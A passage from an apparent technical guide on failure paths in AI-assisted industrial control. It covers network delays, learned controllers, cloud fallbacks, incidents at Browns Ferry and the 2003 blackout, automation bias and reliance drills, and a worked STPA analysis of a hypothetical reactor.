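The reactor's temperature changes far more slowly. If its control loop has k = 0.1 per minute, the same formula gives a limit of nearly 16 minutes. The four-second delay that destabilises the pressure loop is less than half a percent of that limit. Even with no cooling, the contents warm by only 0.07 °C in four seconds. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) notes that delay does not matter if the process stays the same between the measurement and the action. The paper's definition of delay includes the time to take and send a reading, calculate a response, send it and carry it out, so a slow AI model can do as much damage as a slow network.

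Engineers can make a control loop tolerate longer delays by weakening the correction. Halving k raises the pressure loop's delay limit to 6.3 seconds, but the pressure then takes about twice as long to recover from a disturbance.

Jitter is harder to design for than a constant delay. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) notes in a survey of the field that random delays and losses can destabilise a controller designed for perfect timing. A common remedy is a buffer that holds every command until a fixed total delay has passed. This makes the timing predictable, but it slows every command to match the slowest. If delays in the pressure loop vary between 0.5 and 3.5 seconds, a buffer set to 3.5 seconds makes the loop permanently unstable.

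### Learned controllers on poor networks

Developers often train controllers by reinforcement learning in simulators where every reading arrives instantly. *CALF* (Purves and Liò, 2026) measured how such a controller performs over a real network. The main task was CartPole, a standard simulated exercise in which the controller balances a pole on a moving cart and scores a point for each step, up to 500. The simulated cart ran on a small Raspberry Pi computer and the controller on a desktop.

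The normal Wi-Fi link had an average delay of 30 milliseconds (ms) and lost 2% of messages. The researchers added faults to create a degraded link with an average delay of 80 ms, much more jitter and 10% loss. Each score below is an average over ten training runs.

| Training | No network | Ethernet cable | Normal Wi-Fi | Degraded Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without network faults | 495 | 288 | 173 | 92 |
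| With a constant 50 ms delay | 482 | 425 | 348 | 218 |
| With delay, jitter and loss | 476 | 458 | 442 | 378 |

The controller that scored best without a network lost 81% of its score on degraded Wi-Fi. Training with all three faults reduced the loss to 21% but lowered the score on a perfect network by 19 points. The effect was similar but milder in a maze task with a locked door, where degraded Wi-Fi reduced the success rate from 94% to 44% after ordinary training and from 89% to 74% after training with faults.

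In the Ethernet column, the ordinary controller's score fell by more than 200 points, even though the cable added only about 2 ms of delay and lost no data. Something else about running on two machines may explain part of the fall, such as the cart and the controller no longer taking strict turns.

Purves and Liò conclude that jitter and loss do more harm than constant delay. They base this on scores on degraded Wi-Fi, which were 315 after training with random delay alone, 308 with loss alone, and 275 with constant delay. But these scores measure how much each kind of training helped, which is not quite the same as how much harm each fault did. The gaps are also smaller than the typical variation between training runs, and constant-delay training had scored only 218 in the main experiment.

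The scores do not apply directly to a plant, because an unbalanced pole falls much faster than most industrial processes change. In the pressure loop above, an 80 ms delay gives kd = 0.04, far below the limit of 1.57. Wi-Fi delays of this size matter for robots and other fast machinery, but they hardly affect the reactor's temperature.

*On the Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Control for Linear Systems* (Wafi, 2026) used another simulation to compare a learned controller with a conventional one that adapts to the process it controls. Both had to stabilise a process that is unstable without control. When the network lost a command, the process received no control action for that step. Loss rates ranged from 15% to more than 50%, and the process became more unstable partway through each run. The learned controller settled the process faster under its training conditions, but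 the adaptive one coped better with losses and with the changed process.

Wafi also varied how unstable the process became after the change, using a coefficient that ran from 1 to 20. The learned controller kept the process stable at 1 and 2 but failed from 3 upwards, while the adaptive controller succeeded up to 18. The comparison favoured the adaptive controller, because it received an acknowledgement of each delivered command and the learned one had never trained with losses. Training like Purves and Liò's might narrow the gap, but it would not provide a proof of stability, which the adaptive controller has as long as losses stay below a calculated bound.

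A controller needs a rule for what to do when no fresh data arrives. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) compares such rules on simulated robot-arm tasks. An agent that used a learned model to account for the delay did best, and kept a high success rate even under long delays. Acting on the latest available reading worked well for short delays but deteriorated quickly as delays grew. Sending zero-valued commands until new data arrived worked only on the simplest task with short delays, so pausing is not automatically a safe response to missing data.

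### When the controller runs on a distant server

Running a controller in the cloud, or on a nearby "edge" server shared by several machines, adds delays that a network test alone does not measure. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) lists delays from queueing for computing time and solving the control problem, as well as from sending data in both directions. It also lists new ways to fail, including outages, wrongly configured services, unsafe model updates and stolen credentials. If several plants use the same service, one bad update can affect them all, so it is a possible common-cause failure.

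Their review recommends using the cloud to run heavy calculations over long time horizons and coordinate many machines, and using local or edge equipment to run fast, safety-critical loops. By that rule, a distant server could supply the reactor's coolant setpoints, but the pressure loop should stay in the plant.

The review also calls for a local fallback. In the reactor, the PLC could switch to full cooling if no new setpoint arrives within a set time. If the last setpoint was 60 litres a minute and the reactor now needs 100, the contents warm by 4 °C during a ten-minute wait, which leaves them 6 °C below the alarm temperature. With a half-hour wait, the alarm would go off before the PLC switched to full cooling. Ali, Manzoor and colleagues list certifying such fallbacks as an open problem in the field.

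### Browns Ferry: too much traffic

On 19 August 2006, both recirculation pumps stopped at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. These pumps drive water through the reactor core. According to the NRC's information notice of April 2007, their loss left the reactor with high power and low flow, a condition in which the core can become unstable. The operators shut the reactor down by hand, as plant procedures required.

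The pumps' speed controllers had stopped responding. The controller of a water-purification unit had failed at the same time, although it consisted of two redundant PLCs. All these devices shared one Ethernet network, and the plant's owner concluded that excessive traffic had disabled the pump controllers.

On a basic network of this kind, some data packets go to every device, and each device has to spend time reading them even if they are meant for another. Too many packets can delay a device's response to commands or lock it up. Tests at the site confirmed that heavy traffic could make the pump controllers fail, and that the existing network was fast enough to carry that much traffic.

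Nobody established where the traffic came from. The PLC may have malfunctioned and flooded the network, or another source may have overwhelmed both the PLC and the pump controllers. Information from the PLC's vendor suggested that the PLC's failure was probably a symptom of the excess traffic. In a July 2007 letter to Congress, the NRC ruled out a cyberattack because the control network had no connection to networks outside the plant. It also reported that the reactor had been at 40% power and that all the safety systems had worked as designed.

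Before restarting the reactor, the owner disconnected the pump controllers from the network. It also developed firewalls to limit traffic to vulnerable devices. A test that sent the pump controllers only their own commands might have missed the weakness, because the packets that disabled them may have been meant for other equipment. No AI was involved, but a model that collects readings from across a plant adds traffic, so installing one is a reason to test the older devices on the same network.

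### Safety messages over an untrusted network

When a safety function has to send messages over an ordinary network, engineers usually treat the network as a "black channel". They assume it may lose, delay, repeat, reorder or corrupt any message, and put all the protection in the devices at each end. The switches, radios and cables between those devices therefore need no safety certification of their own.

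The sender adds a sequence number and a checksum, a short code calculated from the message's contents. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. With a 32-bit checksum, random corruption escapes detection about once in 4.3 billion corrupted messages. A gap in the sequence numbers reveals a lost message, and a number out of order reveals a repeated or reordered one. The receiver also runs a watchdog, a timer that restarts with each valid message. If the timer runs out because of delay, a partition or an overload, the receiver puts its equipment into a safe state.

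These black-channel checks confirm only that the receiver got what the sender sent, and got it on time, so they cannot detect a message whose content was wrong when it was sent. If the AI chooses a setpoint of 60 litres a minute when the reactor needs 100, the sender still gives the message the correct sequence number and a matching checksum. The message arrives on time and the PLC obeys it. A false reading from a faulty sensor passes the checks in the same way.

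It also depends on the machine having a safe state to go to. A late message stops the machine even when nothing dangerous has happened, so a poor network causes unnecessary shutdowns. Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, measured how much time different links leave before a shutdown. Their test system sent safety messages from a wireless factory sensor to a gateway, and from there to a PLC over Ethernet, Wi-Fi 6 or a private 5G network. They recorded 10,000 cycles for each arrangement in an office with other Wi-Fi networks running. The table gives delays between the gateway and the PLC.

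| Link | Average, no safety checks | Average, with safety checks | Average, with checks and encryption | Longest, with checks and encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet | 1.8 ms | 4.3 ms | 4.1 ms | 9.8 ms |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 3.2 ms | 5.5 ms | 5.5 ms | 76.8 ms |
| Private 5G | 15.4 ms | 27.0 ms | 30.9 ms | 59.4 ms |

The safety checks added more delay than the encryption did, because they require a request and a reply for each message. Wi-Fi was much faster than 5G on average but had a longer maximum delay. With the watchdog set to 65 ms, the encrypted Wi-Fi link would have caused at least one needless shutdown during the test, while the 5G link would have caused none. Beuster and colleagues therefore consider 5G preferable to Wi-Fi for safety functions, though Ethernet performed better than both.

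The test was too short to establish a worst case. The sensor took a reading every 50 ms, so 10,000 readings take a little over eight minutes. By the statistical rule used earlier for the ENEOS plant, finding no late messages in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.03%. At 20 messages a second, a late-message rate that high would cause more than 20 shutdowns an hour. The researchers thank Telekom Deutschland and Ericsson, which both sell 5G, for their support.

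Security also reduced the number of devices that could share the limited radio capacity at the sensor's end. A radio track could support up to eight devices without safety checks, four with them, and two when messages also carried a code to prove who had sent them. A draft European standard, prEN 50742, would require such cryptographic protection for safety messages.

### Deliberate faults

An intruder can cause any of the faults in the catalogue, but some of the defences differ from those used against accidental faults. An ordinary checksum detects accidental corruption, but anyone who alters a message on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match. A cryptographic code prevents this by requiring a secret key, although it does not help if the intruder controls the device that holds the key.

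Such intrusions may soon need less expertise. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models in an isolated laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen took minutes to navigate unfamiliar industrial systems and move physical equipment.

### When the protective response causes harm

Responding to a fault changes the plant, and that change can make a further failure possible. Safety analyses often treat the response as the end of the incident. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) presents a method to search for cases where a response leads to further failure. The method combines a map of how an intruder could move between computers, a diagram of how faults lead to larger failures, and a list of the prescribed responses to each fault. A planning program then looks for any sequence of steps that ends in a chosen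 disaster.

The researchers applied the program to a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman plant, a standard test problem in chemical engineering, with 32 faults and about 190 response steps. The program found a way to rupture the reactor only when the model included the safety responses as well as intrusions and faults. After a pressure sensor failed, the procedure required staff to inspect the PLC's program from an engineering workstation that was normally off the network. Connecting the workstation exposed it to an intruder who was already on the network.

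Isolating the workstation during the inspection removed this path. Skipping the inspection removed it too, but then nobody would check the PLC's program after a fault. The method shows whether a path exists in the model but doesn't estimate how likely it is, and it finds only paths whose steps someone has entered. The researchers confirmed this path by replaying it on a test bench of virtual machines.

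An automated response to an intrusion can do harm more directly. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an AI agent to defend an emulated network with three supervisory computers and two PLCs that control water tanks. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network packets and uses them to estimate how far an intruder has got. It then does nothing, resets one computer, resets one tank's process, or resets everything. A reset removes the intruder's access but can also interrupt the process.

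The agent learned to keep its total penalty low. A tank that an intruder has tampered with adds 10 points per period, and resetting a tank adds 3, so a reset lowers the expected penalty within one period if the probability of tampering exceeds 30%. The agent can therefore be acting as trained when it resets a tank that is probably working normally.

The penalty for a reset is 3 points whether the tank is half empty or about to overflow. The agent could not tell these situations apart, because packet counts do not include the water level. More training would not help, as with the identical commands discussed earlier. The contents of the imaginary reactor would warm by at most 2 °C during a two-minute restart of the coolant PLC, even if the valve closed. Two minutes without control could have a far more serious effect on the pressure in the other example.

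The agent defended the emulated network well, and its best version performed almost as well as one that knew exactly what the intruder had done. But its estimates rely on a model of how the attacker behaves, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*. Every evaluation run also included an attacker, while a real plant may go years without one. In such a plant, the number of needless restarts would matter at least as much as the number of intrusions stopped. Le and Stadler say their work does not yet consider operational safety, and they plan to add safety constraints when they try the approach on an industrial test system.

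## How do human operators add failure paths, and how can they be tested?

When cooling fails in the imaginary reactor, the operator has ten minutes to restore it between the alarm at 190 °C and the trip at 200 °C. In that time, they must notice the alarm, believe it, find the cause and act. An AI system can interfere with each of these steps, especially if it also controls what appears on the screen.

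### What an operator is worth in a safety argument

Engineers often estimate how frequently a hazard will occur by listing the layers of protection against it and multiplying the probabilities that they fail. Suppose the reactor loses its cooling 0.1 times a year, the operator misses the alarm or reacts too late with probability 0.1, and the trip fails with probability 0.01. These are round, assumed figures, and the trip is a little less reliable than in the earlier examples. The reactor then reaches the hazard

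0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

times a year, or once in 10,000 years. Without the operator, it would do so once in 1,000 years.

The multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose the AI that sets the coolant flow also filters out false alarms. If a fault in its temperature data makes it cut the coolant, the same fault may make it suppress the real alarm. The operator then has no alarm to respond to, so the operator's factor of 0.1 becomes 1 and the rate rises tenfold, to 0.001 a year. Even if only one upset in ten happens this way, the rate is 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) × 0.01 = 0.00019 a year, nearly double the original figure.

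A late alert does less damage than a missing one, but it leaves the operator less time to act. If the AI spends four minutes checking each alarm before showing it, the reactor's contents have reached 194 °C by the time the operator sees the alarm, and six minutes remain before the trip instead of ten. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, use the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment at which an action can start and still take effect before the deadline. If a standby coolant pump takes four minutes to start, the operator has six minutes to decide after a prompt alarm, but only two after a late one.

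### Why automation makes the operator's job harder

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that operators may matter more as control systems become more advanced. She was writing mainly about process plants, where designers automated the tasks they could and left the rest to the operator. The remaining work was usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed, and she thought automation made people worse at both.

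Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. An operator who has only watched for years may have become inexperienced again, and will probably have to take over just when the process needs unusual handling. A sudden handover makes this harder. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but the reactor's operator has only ten minutes from alarm to trip.

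Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the process, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions an impossible task when the owner installed the computer because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can.

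Good control can also hide a developing fault. If scale builds up in the reactor's cooling jacket, the AI can compensate by raising the coolant flow week after week. The temperature stays at 180 °C, so an operator who watches only the temperature sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the AI can't add more cooling.

Bainbridge's remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She also discussed displays wired directly to the main instruments and "alarms on alarms". For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, because a person cannot react in time. Her last irony was that the most successful automated plants, where operators rarely intervene, may need the most investment in operator training.

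### What later evidence supports

Concern about lost manual skill is widespread, but measurements are scarce. According to CyberScoop, the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners warns that heavy reliance on AI may erode the skills staff need when the AI fails. Maritime professionals raised a similar concern in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), a survey about an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. Neither source measures the loss, and figures on how many plants could still run by hand are hard to find. At the ENEOS plant, someone hired since the AI took over the two valves may never have adjusted them during normal operation.

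There is more experimental evidence for over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output too much and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Overriding an AI in a plant may also take extra effort, such as switching a controller to manual and working out a new setpoint.

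Experts doing their own work seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts on realistic tasks, and the few studies that did find it under those conditions had much weaker evidence for it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy were also less susceptible than the general public.

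Less susceptible operators can still rely too much on AI, and one wrong decision in a control room can be serious. Kang's *A Deliberate Cognitive Friction Framework for AI Overreliance Mitigation in Nuclear MCRs* lists accepting a wrong diagnosis, entering the wrong procedure and omitting an essential safety action. Explanations from the AI may not prevent such errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong.

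### Confusion about who is in control

An operator can judge the situation correctly and still fail to control it. Suppose the reactor's operator sees the temperature rising and raises the coolant setpoint from 80 to 120 litres a minute. If the AI is still active, its next message may change the setpoint back to 80 while the operator is looking at another screen.

The reverse can happen when the AI hands over control automatically, as it did in the cooling trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane. If the reactor's AI stopped sending setpoints and the operator missed the change, the coolant might go unadjusted. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* draws lessons from shipping, offshore energy and spaceflight, including clear lines of authority and screens that show what the automation will do next.

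### The silent alarm failure of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout in north-eastern North America left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official investigation, *August 14th Blackout*, describes how software and people failed together in the Ohio control room of the utility FirstEnergy.

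| Time | Equipment and software | People |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | Neither the operators nor the IT staff realise |
| 14:27 | A high-voltage line disconnects and reconnects | A neighbouring utility phones at 14:32, but the operator dismisses the report |
| 14:41 | The main server fails and the stalled alarm software moves to the backup | IT staff receive an automatic page |
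| 14:54 | The backup server fails too | IT staff start work without telling the operators |
| 15:05 | A line touches a tree and disconnects | The operators receive no alarm |
| 15:08 | The main server restarts with the alarms still frozen | IT staff believe they have fixed it and do not check with the operators |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more lines touch trees and disconnect | Callers report possible problems, but the operators do not recognise the pattern |
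| 15:42 | The alarms are still frozen | An operator tells the IT staff about the alarms |
| About 16:06 | Failures start to cascade across the grid | |

The rest of FirstEnergy's control system generally kept collecting valid data. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have searched the screens by hand, though this would have been slow. Instead, they took the silence to mean that the grid was healthy, and used their outdated picture of it to discount what callers told them. Some paper charts on the wall had gone flat because the computer driving them had locked up, but there is no sign that anyone noticed.

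The backup server did not fix the problem because it took over the stalled program, a common-cause failure of the kind described earlier. The restart check confirmed that the programs were running, but not that a new event would produce an alarm. Better communication would not have been enough, because, as the technical report *August 14, 2003, Blackout* points out, no periodic check covered the alarm software. The IT staff would therefore have been unaware of its failure for at least 40 minutes, until the backup server failed, even if they had done everything right afterwards.

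The regional grid coordinator had a similar lapse. An analyst fixing a fault in a program that estimates the state of the grid switched off the setting that ran it automatically every five minutes. He forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. That program and another that depended on it were effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

Neither failure involved AI, and FirstEnergy's three lines disconnected because of overgrown trees, not software. For over an hour, however, the operators provided almost none of the protection that a safety argument would have assumed.

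### An AI assistant in a simulated formaldehyde plant

In an alarm flood, one fault sets off so many alarms that the operator struggles to find the important ones. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested whether an AI assistant helps people deal with alarms, including a flood. Ninety-two people worked with a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol, and the analysis included 87 of them. One group had no special support. A second had alarms ranked by priority, a third also had its procedures on screen instead of on paper, and a fourth had all of this plus the AI assistant, which detected faults early, described their possible consequences and listed steps adapted to the situation.

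Every group faced three scenarios. In the easiest, automatic pressure control failed in the methanol tank. In the next, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply, and the backup started slowly. In the hardest, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off an alarm flood. Participants had to prevent a shutdown for 18 minutes, the time a field operator supposedly needed to repair the fault.

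In the first two scenarios, the AI group reacted and recovered faster than the group with only ranked alarms and on-screen procedures, and it had fewer alarms. In the second, it also adjusted the pump more accurately and had less severe outcomes. But its error rate did not differ significantly from the other group's in any scenario. The researchers also report better "overall performance" in the first two, but they calculated that score from recovery times, so it repeats the finding about faster recovery. During the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms.

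Amazu and colleagues then estimated each group's probability of success with two statistical models. The first figure in each cell below comes from a Bayesian network, which models how the measurements depend on one another. The second comes from a logistic regression, which combines the measurements as a weighted sum.

| Support | Tank pressure | Nitrogen supply | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
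| None | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.69 / 0.79 | 0.22 / 0.31 |
| Ranked alarms | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.52 / 0.38 |
| Ranked alarms and on-screen procedures | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.36 / 0.43 |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures and AI | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.31 / 0.45 |

For the alarm flood, the AI group's estimated chance of success ranks third of four in the Bayesian network and first in the regression, but it is below one half in both. The regression is weak evidence for the AI here because it uses a single coefficient for the type of support. This treats the four conditions as equal steps on a scale, which pushes the estimates up from the first group to the last.

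The study made 96 comparisons between groups and describes no correction for multiple comparisons. If support had no effect, about five would still appear significant at the usual 5% level. The AI group's faster reactions and recoveries would remain significant after a strict correction, but the finding that ranked alarms reduced errors during the flood (p = 0.034) would not. With about 21 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences in success rates of around 40 percentage points or more.

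Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25. In the first two scenarios, the fault began 60 seconds after the start, so participants didn't have to notice it after hours of uneventful monitoring. Amazu and colleagues also don't describe giving participants any deliberately wrong advice. The experiment therefore measured how an assistant helps an alert student, but not whether an experienced operator on a long shift would catch the assistant's mistakes.

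### Studies with professional operators

Researchers often use students because licensed operators have little time for experiments. *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators* gives this reason for recruiting 23 students to a study of nuclear control-room work. A possible compromise is to start with novices and then check the findings with experienced people. The NRC ran three large experiments with novices on nuclear control-room tasks, then validated the results in a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator.

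In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory presented an early method for testing how grid operators use AI. They applied it to a neural network that recommends how to keep a grid within its limits if any one piece of equipment fails. They timed the operator and recorded heart-rate variability, which falls as mental workload rises, then followed up with a trust questionnaire and an interview.

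Such a problem can have several good solutions, so Wenskovitch and colleagues scored answers with two penalties rather than marking them right or wrong. One penalty measured how much the operator changed the grid, and the other measured how far the grid's components were outside their limits. Only one pilot participant tried the method, so it is useful as a design for later experiments but provides little evidence about operators.

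More recent studies with professionals have often measured opinions. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, students expected AI to affect their work more than experienced controllers did, and were more willing to use it. This difference is another reason for caution about student samples. The European project AI4REALNET has a broader test protocol, with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the protocol includes simulated failures and cyberattacks as well as measures of workload and trust.

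*German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* reports that grid control rooms still have no standard method for evaluating their assistance systems. Grid companies are using AI there anyway. In *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster give the example of GridOptions, a tool at the grid operator TenneT.

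### Testing operators and AI together

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Counting how often an operator agrees with the AI measures neither. If the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, an operator who accepts all its advice also gets 95 right but misses all five errors.

Tests need to score operators separately for when the AI's advice is correct and when it is incorrect. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI model's two leading answers to questions the model had low confidence about. This raised their accuracy well above the baseline when the model was right, but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong.

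Suppose a test with the reactor's operators gives these invented results:

| Condition | Operators who restore cooling in time |
|---|---|
| Without the AI | 90% |
| With correct AI advice | 98% |
| With wrong AI advice | 40% |

If the AI is right 95% of the time, the operator's overall success rate with it is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.95. On average, the AI halves the operator's probability of failure, from 0.1 to 0.05. But if the AI's errors cause the upsets and its advice is wrong each time, the operator fails with probability 0.6. The hazard rate becomes 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.0006 a year, six times the original figure. If drift reduces the AI's accuracy below about 86%, these operators do better without it even on average.

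Repeating the unaided test every six months or so would show whether manual skill is fading.

To measure how well operators perform when an AI assistant's advice is wrong, testers have to introduce errors on purpose. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) calls such an exercise a reliance drill and compares it to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. Investigators choose an error that matters but is not too obvious, assess the risk and run the drill. Afterwards, they check for harm and help anyone who followed the bad advice. In the reactor, the assistant might attribute a rising temperature to a faulty sensor when the coolant pump is failing.

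Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. A drill to test for it should therefore measure how well operators perform both with and without the AI. If an operator misses a failing pump after following wrong AI advice, but would have missed it alone too, they need training in diagnosing pumps rather than a warning about trusting AI.

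An unannounced drill during normal work is realistic, but it can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Hunter and colleagues would allow some drills at work if investigators can stop them before serious harm, but they would confine the riskiest to a training environment. Giving operators wrong advice about a live chemical reactor surely belongs in that group. A simulator, such as Grid2Op for power grids, can replace the real process in these drills.

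Drills can also change the behaviour they measure. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators attentive, because the operators would stop trusting it. Hunter and colleagues accept that people may overcorrect and start rejecting good advice, and recommend a debriefing after each drill. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* calls for testers to measure whether people leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors, because otherwise an operator who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Reliance drills are still a proposal, and Hunter and colleagues did not test them in an experiment.

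The workload should resemble a real shift, with long quiet periods, routine tasks and phone calls as well as alarm floods. Some sessions should include a handover in the middle of an upset. In another scenario, based on the 2003 blackout, the testers freeze the alarms but leave the other displays working. A colleague then phones with news that contradicts what the operator believes about the plant, and the testers time how long the operator takes to suspect that the alarms have failed.

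The safety argument depends on the slowest operators, so an average response time is not enough. Suppose 90% of operators restore cooling within ten minutes, but only 70% do so within six. The four-minute alert delay leaves them six minutes instead of ten, which raises the operator's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.3 and the hazard rate to 0.0003 a year, even if everyone works as fast as before.

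Small tests cannot support strong claims about the reliability of operators, just as they cannot for machines. By the statistical rule used earlier, showing that operators fail no more than one time in ten takes about 30 independent trials without a failure. Showing that they fail no more than one time in a hundred takes about 300.

### Does a person in the loop count as a safeguard?

People can deal with situations that nobody planned for. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety specialists tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of their solutions would work without it. The incidents at Browns Ferry and Hatch offer some support, because operators at both plants had to intervene manually. Amazu and colleagues note that plants typically do not automate recovery from safety alarms because the possible causes vary widely.

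Sceptics can reply that a person who gets all their information from the AI is not a separate layer of protection. FirstEnergy's control room was staffed throughout the hour when its alarms were silent. Supervising a computer can also add work. Bainbridge cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well. The EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to consider people's tendency to over-rely on them.

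The disagreement arises partly from considering different upsets. If a coolant pump fails while the instruments still work, a practised operator with ten minutes to respond could justify the factor of 0.1, if tests support it. If the AI causes the upset and also controls the only alarm, the same operator should get no credit. *What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that training can reduce automation bias, but a trained operator still needs a working alarm. The operator can be credited in both cases only if the reactor has a temperature display and an alarm that the AI cannot alter, with their own sensor and wiring.

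## How are failure paths turned into tests?

The staff at Browns Ferry and Hatch discovered how their equipment could fail only after the reactors had shut down. To find failure paths earlier, engineers need to list systematically the ways a plant can reach a hazard, then turn each one into a test with set conditions and a pass criterion.

### Starting from the parts

A fault tree starts with the accident and works down to its causes. For the imaginary reactor, the top event is "the contents reach 220 °C", which happens if the cooling is inadequate and the trip fails. The cooling is inadequate if, for example, the pump stops, the valve sticks or the PLC fails. A minimal cut set is a group of events that together cause the top event, with none that could be left out, such as "pump stops" and "trip fails". If the AI and the trip share a temperature sensor, "sensor sticks low" is a cut set by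 itself, because it causes both inadequate cooling and a failed trip.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list every component, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure. One row for the reactor might be "flow meter reads high; PLC closes the valve too far; contents warm up". They rate each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings to decide what to fix first.

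In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the plant's design and applies guide words such as "no", "less", "more" and "reverse" to each flow, temperature and pressure. For "less coolant flow", the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what protects against it. HAZOP is common in chemical and nuclear plants. A deviation can have causes other than a broken part, so HAZOP can find some failure paths that FMEA misses, but the team still has to think of them.

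In the earlier example, the PLC had no fault when it held the coolant at 60 litres a minute, so an FMEA of the PLC's possible failures would miss this case. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) treats harm from AI as an emergent property, which arises from interactions between equipment, people and institutions rather than from any single part alone.

### STPA on the reactor

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, then ask why a person or machine might give them. Besides broken parts, the causes they consider include design errors, human misjudgement, organisational problems and conflicts between controllers, according to *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023).

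The first step is to name the losses and hazards. In the reactor, the losses are injury to people, damage to the plant and a release of chemicals to the surroundings. The hazard is the contents reaching 220 °C, which could lead to all three losses.

The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information each controller receives. The same information fits in a table:

| Controller | What it can do | What it learns in return |
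|---|---|---|
| Operator | Set the AI's limits, switch it off | The AI's display, the alarm |
| AI model | Change the coolant setpoint | Temperature readings, sent through a gateway |
| PLC | Move the coolant valve | The measured coolant flow |
| Trip | Stop the reaction | Its own temperature sensor |

A fuller diagram would also include the managers who set energy targets and the supplier who retrains the model.

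In the third step, analysts take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe in four ways. For the AI's action "reduce coolant flow", the answers are:

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The contents get too cold, so unreacted material builds up and later reacts all at once |
| Given when it is unsafe | The AI reduces the flow while the feed is rising |
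| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The AI reduces the flow before the operator has cut the feed |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The AI keeps the flow low after the temperature has returned to 180 °C |

The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. In one scenario for the last row, the contents have cooled to 176 °C, and the AI correctly cuts the coolant from 100 litres a minute to 60 to warm them. The gateway then stops receiving new readings and, as its designers intended, repeats the last one. The alarm has a separate sensor.

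| Minutes | True temperature | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 176 °C | The AI cuts the coolant, and its reading freezes |
| 10 | 180 °C | The AI should restore the coolant, but its reading is still 176 °C |
| 35 | 190 °C | The alarm sounds while the operator is dealing with a pump on another unit |
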